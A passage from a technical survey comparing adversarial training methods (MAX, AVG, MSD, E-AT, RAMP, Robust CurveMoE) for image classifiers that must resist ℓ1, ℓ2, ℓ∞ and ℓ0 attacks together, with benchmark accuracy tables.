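A joint network that was as robust as both single-norm networks would have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, the ℓ1-trained network's accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. MAX's union accuracy was 5.1 points below that limit, but its clean accuracy was about the same as that of the single-norm networks.

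Both joint networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more of the training set because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks.

### Choosing the norm at every step

AVG and MAX run each attack without regard to the others. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined them into one attack called multi steepest descent (MSD). From the current change δ, each step works as follows:

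1. Compute the gradient once.
2. For each norm p, take that norm's steepest step v_p and project the result onto its allowed set: δ_p = Π_p(δ + v_p).
3. Run the network on all the candidates and keep the δ_p with the highest loss.

For ℓ1, the step changes several values at once, much as SLIDE does. An attack can begin with an ℓ∞ step and continue with an ℓ1 step, but switching norms late can discard much of the change already made. If that change uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image, projecting it onto an ℓ1 budget of 12 removes seven-eighths of it.

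With three norms, each step needs three forward passes to compare the candidates but only one backward pass. Croce and Hein estimate that this takes about twice as much computation as training on one norm, compared with nearly three times as much for MAX.

On CIFAR-10, with budgets of ℓ∞ = 0.03, ℓ2 = 0.5 and ℓ1 = 12, Maini and colleagues reported union accuracies of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. Clean accuracies were 81.1%, 84.6% and 81.0%, respectively. The 47.0% was slightly too high, because the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack later reduced the MSD network's accuracy to 46.5%, and union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under any single norm.

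On handwritten digits, at ℓ∞ = 0.3, ℓ2 = 2 and ℓ1 = 10, MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy, MAX 42.1% and AVG 34.9%, all with clean accuracy above 98%. The MAX and AVG networks relied more on the threshold filters that mask gradients from ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. They were also hard to tune. Only 10% of the training settings that Maini and colleagues tried for MAX gave more than 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the MSD settings gave more than 50%.

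### Training only on the extremes

The cheapest way to include several norms is to use one per batch. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), from Madaan, Shin and Hwang, picks ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 at random. Croce and Hein's extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) leaves out ℓ2 and picks ℓ1 or ℓ∞ with probability

$$P(p) = \frac{\text{err}_p}{\text{err}_1 + \text{err}_\infty},$$

where err_p is the network's recent error rate on training batches attacked under norm p. If ℓ∞ attacks currently fool the network on 60% of images and ℓ1 attacks on 40%, E-AT uses ℓ∞ for 60% of batches. It already has these error rates from earlier batches, so it needs no extra attacks.

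Leaving out ℓ2 relies on a geometric argument. The boundary of a linear classifier is flat. If the whole ℓ∞ cube and the whole ℓ1 octahedron around an image lie on the correct side of it, so does every point on a straight line between the two shapes. The classifier is therefore robust on their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the hull has a radius of about

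$$\epsilon_2 \approx \sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}.$$

With an ℓ1 budget of 12 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.61, which covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the union of the two balls has a radius of only 0.22, so the argument depends on the model also resisting perturbations in the part of the hull outside both balls.

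Many neural networks are only piecewise linear. Croce and Hein tested the argument by fine-tuning a network with several pairs of budgets, from ℓ∞ = 16/255 with ℓ1 = 6 to ℓ∞ = 4/255 with ℓ1 = 24. The pairs had the same hull radius, but the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union of the two shapes ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. Robustness to ℓ2 attacks was similar for every pair, as expected from the equal hull radii.

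They also trained the same ResNet-18 with each method on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ = 8/255, ℓ2 = 0.5 and ℓ1 = 12. The times come from fine-tuning runs on that architecture.

| Training | Seconds per pass through the data | Clean | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 151 | 84.0% | 59.7% | 6.3% |
| SAT | 161 | 83.9% | 68.0% | 40.4% |
| AVG | 479 | 84.6% | 68.4% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 466 | 80.4% | 66.0% | 44.0% |
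| MSD | 306 | 81.1% | 65.9% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 160 | 81.9% | 66.4% | 42.4% |

Although E-AT did not train on ℓ2 attacks, it resisted them as well as MAX and MSD did. Its union accuracy was about 1.5 points lower than theirs, but it trained in a third of the time MAX took. The large gap that Maini and colleagues found between MSD and MAX does not appear in these results, which suggests that their MAX network was poorly trained. The best network trained on ℓ∞ alone had 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, so MAX came within about four points of that upper limit.

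An adversarially trained model can be fine-tuned to resist several types of attack. Croce and Hein used E-AT to fine-tune a large CIFAR-10 network that had 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 8.1% under ℓ1. After three passes, its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points. On ImageNet, at ℓ∞ = 4/255, ℓ2 = 2 and ℓ1 = 255, a single pass raised the union accuracy of an XCiT-S transformer from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%. Fine-tuning worked poorly on networks with no prior adversarial training, leaving them with low clean accuracy and weak robustness.

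### Attacks that split their budget

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker picks one norm for each image. An affine attack mixes two. It chooses a fraction β between 0 and 1, spends that share of the first budget and the remaining share of the second, and adds the two changes together:

$$\delta = \delta_1 + \delta_2, \qquad \delta_1 \in \beta S_1, \quad \delta_2 \in (1-\beta)S_2.$$

With β = ½, for example, the attacker can change every value by up to 2/255 and also make ℓ1 changes that total up to 1000/255, half of each budget in Tramèr and Boneh's test. When S₁ and S₂ are the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 sets, the changes allowed in an affine attack are exactly those in the convex hull that E-AT relies on. A linear classifier that resists each attack separately therefore resists every mixture of them.

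Deep networks came close to the prediction for linear models. Tramèr and Boneh combined the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks by updating the two perturbations alternately, which lowered the accuracy of their MAX network on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. They consider this consistent with the linear prediction, although the combined attack broke about 31 more of the 1,000 test images.

Combining ℓ∞ changes with shifts and rotations lowered accuracy more, because shifting an image isn't the same as adding a fixed change to it. For networks trained on both kinds of attack, combining them reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits. Accuracy against each kind separately can therefore overstate resistance to an attacker who combines them.

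### RAMP, S2O and the effect of the budgets

Jiang and Singh's RAMP adds a penalty that pulls the network's outputs under attacks in different norms towards each other. A network that gives an image similar scores under an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ1 attack is less likely to resist one and fail the other. RAMP also mixes part of the ordinary training update into the adversarial one, as described earlier, to recover clean accuracy. Comparing outputs across norms requires more than one attack on the same image, and the ordinary update adds computation, so RAMP needs more computation per pass than E-AT.

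*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights, estimated from the correlations between the network's internal values. The penalty lengthened each pass of ordinary ℓ∞ training by about a fifth. The table gives clean accuracy followed by union accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, all with an ℓ1 budget of 12. The middle row comes from Croce and Hein and the others from Jin and colleagues.

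| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets | E-AT | MAX | RAMP | RAMP with S2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 and 0.5 | 87.2% / 55.4% | 85.6% / 56.4% | 86.3% / 59.1% | 87.1% / 59.9% |
| 8/255 and 0.5 | 81.9% / 42.4% | 80.4% / 44.0% | – | – |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | 83.5% / 25.5% | 74.6% / 35.6% | 74.4% / 37.1% | 74.9% / 37.5% |

The budgets affect union accuracy far more than the method does. RAMP's lead over MAX is 2.7 points in the first row and 1.5 in the last, but RAMP's union accuracy differs by 22 points between those rows.

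E-AT's low score in the last row is expected from the geometry. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is far larger than the hull radius of 0.61, so training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks no longer covers it. E-AT kept only 25.5% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 35.7% for MAX, which had trained on them, but E-AT's clean accuracy was almost nine points higher.

S2O may help RAMP a little, but its gains of 0.8 and 0.4 points of union accuracy are too small to establish that, because results can vary as much between runs of the same method. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning runs, union accuracy varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points. E-AT's last two results differ by 1.6 points of clean accuracy, although they should come from essentially the same training, since E-AT never trains on ℓ2.

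### Separate experts for separate norms

Instead of making one set of weights handle every norm, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, built a network that chooses between several. They started with one network trained on ℓ1 attacks, with weights θ₁, and one trained on ℓ∞ attacks, with weights θ₂, and joined them by a curve of intermediate networks:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

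They trained the bend ω with MSD so that networks all along the curve would be robust. From the curve they picked the best network for clean images and the best for each of the three norms, excluding any that were not robust enough against attacks in their worst norm. The final model keeps four versions of its three most sensitive layers, one from each chosen network, and uses a single version of every other layer. At each of the three sensitive layers, a small router picks one version, called an expert, for each image.

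The table gives clean accuracy followed by union accuracy. The CIFAR-100 budgets were ℓ∞ = 8/255, ℓ2 = 0.5 and ℓ1 = 12. The ImageNet-100 budgets were ℓ∞ = 4/255, ℓ2 = 2 and ℓ1 = 75.

| | MSD | Single network from a curve | Robust CurveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 54.72% / 15.21% | 55.65% / 15.86% | 58.34% / 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | 69.90% / 35.84% | 67.22% / 37.52% | 73.58% / 39.65% |

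The improvement takes a lot of training. On CIFAR-100, each of the two starting networks took 150 passes through the data, the curve took 50, and the final model took another 50.

An attacker can also target the router. Zhang and Wang ran an ℓ∞ attack designed to both steer each image to the ℓ1 expert and fool that expert. Accuracy fell to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100, both below the union accuracies in the table. If this attack used the same ℓ∞ budget, the true union accuracy can't be higher than those figures. The model's lead would then disappear on CIFAR-100 and shrink to less than one percentage point on ImageNet-100.

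Standard tests can even make a less robust design look better. When Zhang and Wang allowed more specialised experts on ImageNet-100, accuracy under the ordinary ℓ∞ attack rose from 41.96% to 47.53%, but accuracy under the steering attack fell to 15.67%.

### Does the optimiser matter?

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and changed only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attacks, choosing one norm per batch. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual optimiser. AdamW scales each weight's update separately, and Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction.

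The table gives each network's clean accuracy and its union accuracy at ℓ∞ = 8/255, ℓ2 = 0.5 and ℓ1 = 12, using the version saved when its ℓ∞ robustness was highest.

| | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.2% / 40.4% | 66.3% / 36.5% | 77.5% / 39.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 78.2% / 37.7% | 75.4% / 37.2% | 73.3% / 37.9% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 75.4% / 36.5% | 72.4% / 34.7% | 76.4% / 39.2% |
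| ViT-B | 66.4% / 29.6% | 27.2% / 12.0% | 61.5% / 27.0% |
| ViT-L | 69.9% / 32.5% | 26.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 28.2% |

Muon beat AdamW on union accuracy in every comparison, by a wide margin on the transformers, but it clearly beat SGD only on WideResNet-34-20. SGD may have underperformed there, since its union accuracy fell as the convolutional networks grew, although larger networks are usually more robust. A fourth optimiser, SAM, reached 40.6% union accuracy on WideResNet-34-10, higher than the other three, but it needs two backward passes per update.

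Muon added less than an hour to a training run of about 52 hours on WideResNet-34-20. It also made early stopping more important, because by the end of that run clean accuracy had risen to 86.5% but accuracy under ℓ1 attacks had collapsed to 11.1%, bringing union accuracy down to the same level.

### Does any of this cover ℓ0?

None of the joint methods above trains on pixel-sparse attacks, though ℓ1 training covers some of them automatically. Maini and colleagues note that an ℓ1 attacker is stronger than an ℓ0 attacker with the same budget, because changing k values by at most 1 each gives a total change of at most k. But an ℓ1 budget of 12 is guaranteed to cover changes to only 12 values, or four fully recoloured pixels. Recolouring 20 pixels can far exceed that budget and take the image well outside the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sets.

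Croce and Hein tested jointly trained networks against an ℓ0 attack. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with each method and ran eight attacks that none of the networks had trained on: the ℓ0 attack, patches, frames around the image, fog, snow, striped noise, warping and changes to the JPEG encoding. The last column counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under all eight attacks.

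| Trained on | Clean | ℓ0 attack | All eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.9% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| ℓ2 | 87.8% | 13.2% | 4.5% |
| ℓ1 | 83.5% | 40.9% | 8.6% |
| AVG | 82.0% | 39.7% | 10.9% |
| MAX | 80.1% | 35.1% | 15.3% |
| MSD | 81.0% | 36.9% | 12.9% |
| E-AT | 79.1% | 39.5% | 15.9% |

Joint training kept most of the ℓ0 robustness that comes from ℓ1 training but added none. The jointly trained MAX and E-AT networks did withstand all eight attacks on nearly twice as many images as the ℓ1-trained network. The ℓ0 scores are useful for comparing these networks with each other, but they shouldn't be compared with the 20-pixel results for sAT and sTRADES, which come from the later and stronger Sparse-AutoAttack.

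The last column is a union that includes ℓ0 but leaves out the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks used in training. For handwritten digits, accuracy under a union of ℓ0, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks can be estimated for a classifier by Schott and colleagues, which compares each image with a learned model of every digit and uses no adversarial training. Maini and colleagues cite accuracies of 77% at ℓ∞ = 0.3, 39% at ℓ2 = 1.5 and 82% at 12 changed pixels for the version that first converts images to black and white. Its union accuracy is therefore at most 39%. Croce and Hein note that a stronger attack has since lowered the measured ℓ0 robustness of this family of models.

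These results leave open whether one CIFAR-10 network can resist ℓ∞, ℓ1 and 20-pixel attacks together. AVG and MAX could include a pixel-sparse attack without changing their formulas, but sAT already needs 20 attack steps per image for ℓ0 alone. Extending E-AT would be harder because its geometric argument doesn't cover ℓ0 attacks.

On binary inputs, the attacks mixed in AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA all produce sets of flipped bits, so they belong to a single threat model. Training on them is therefore not joint training in this sense.
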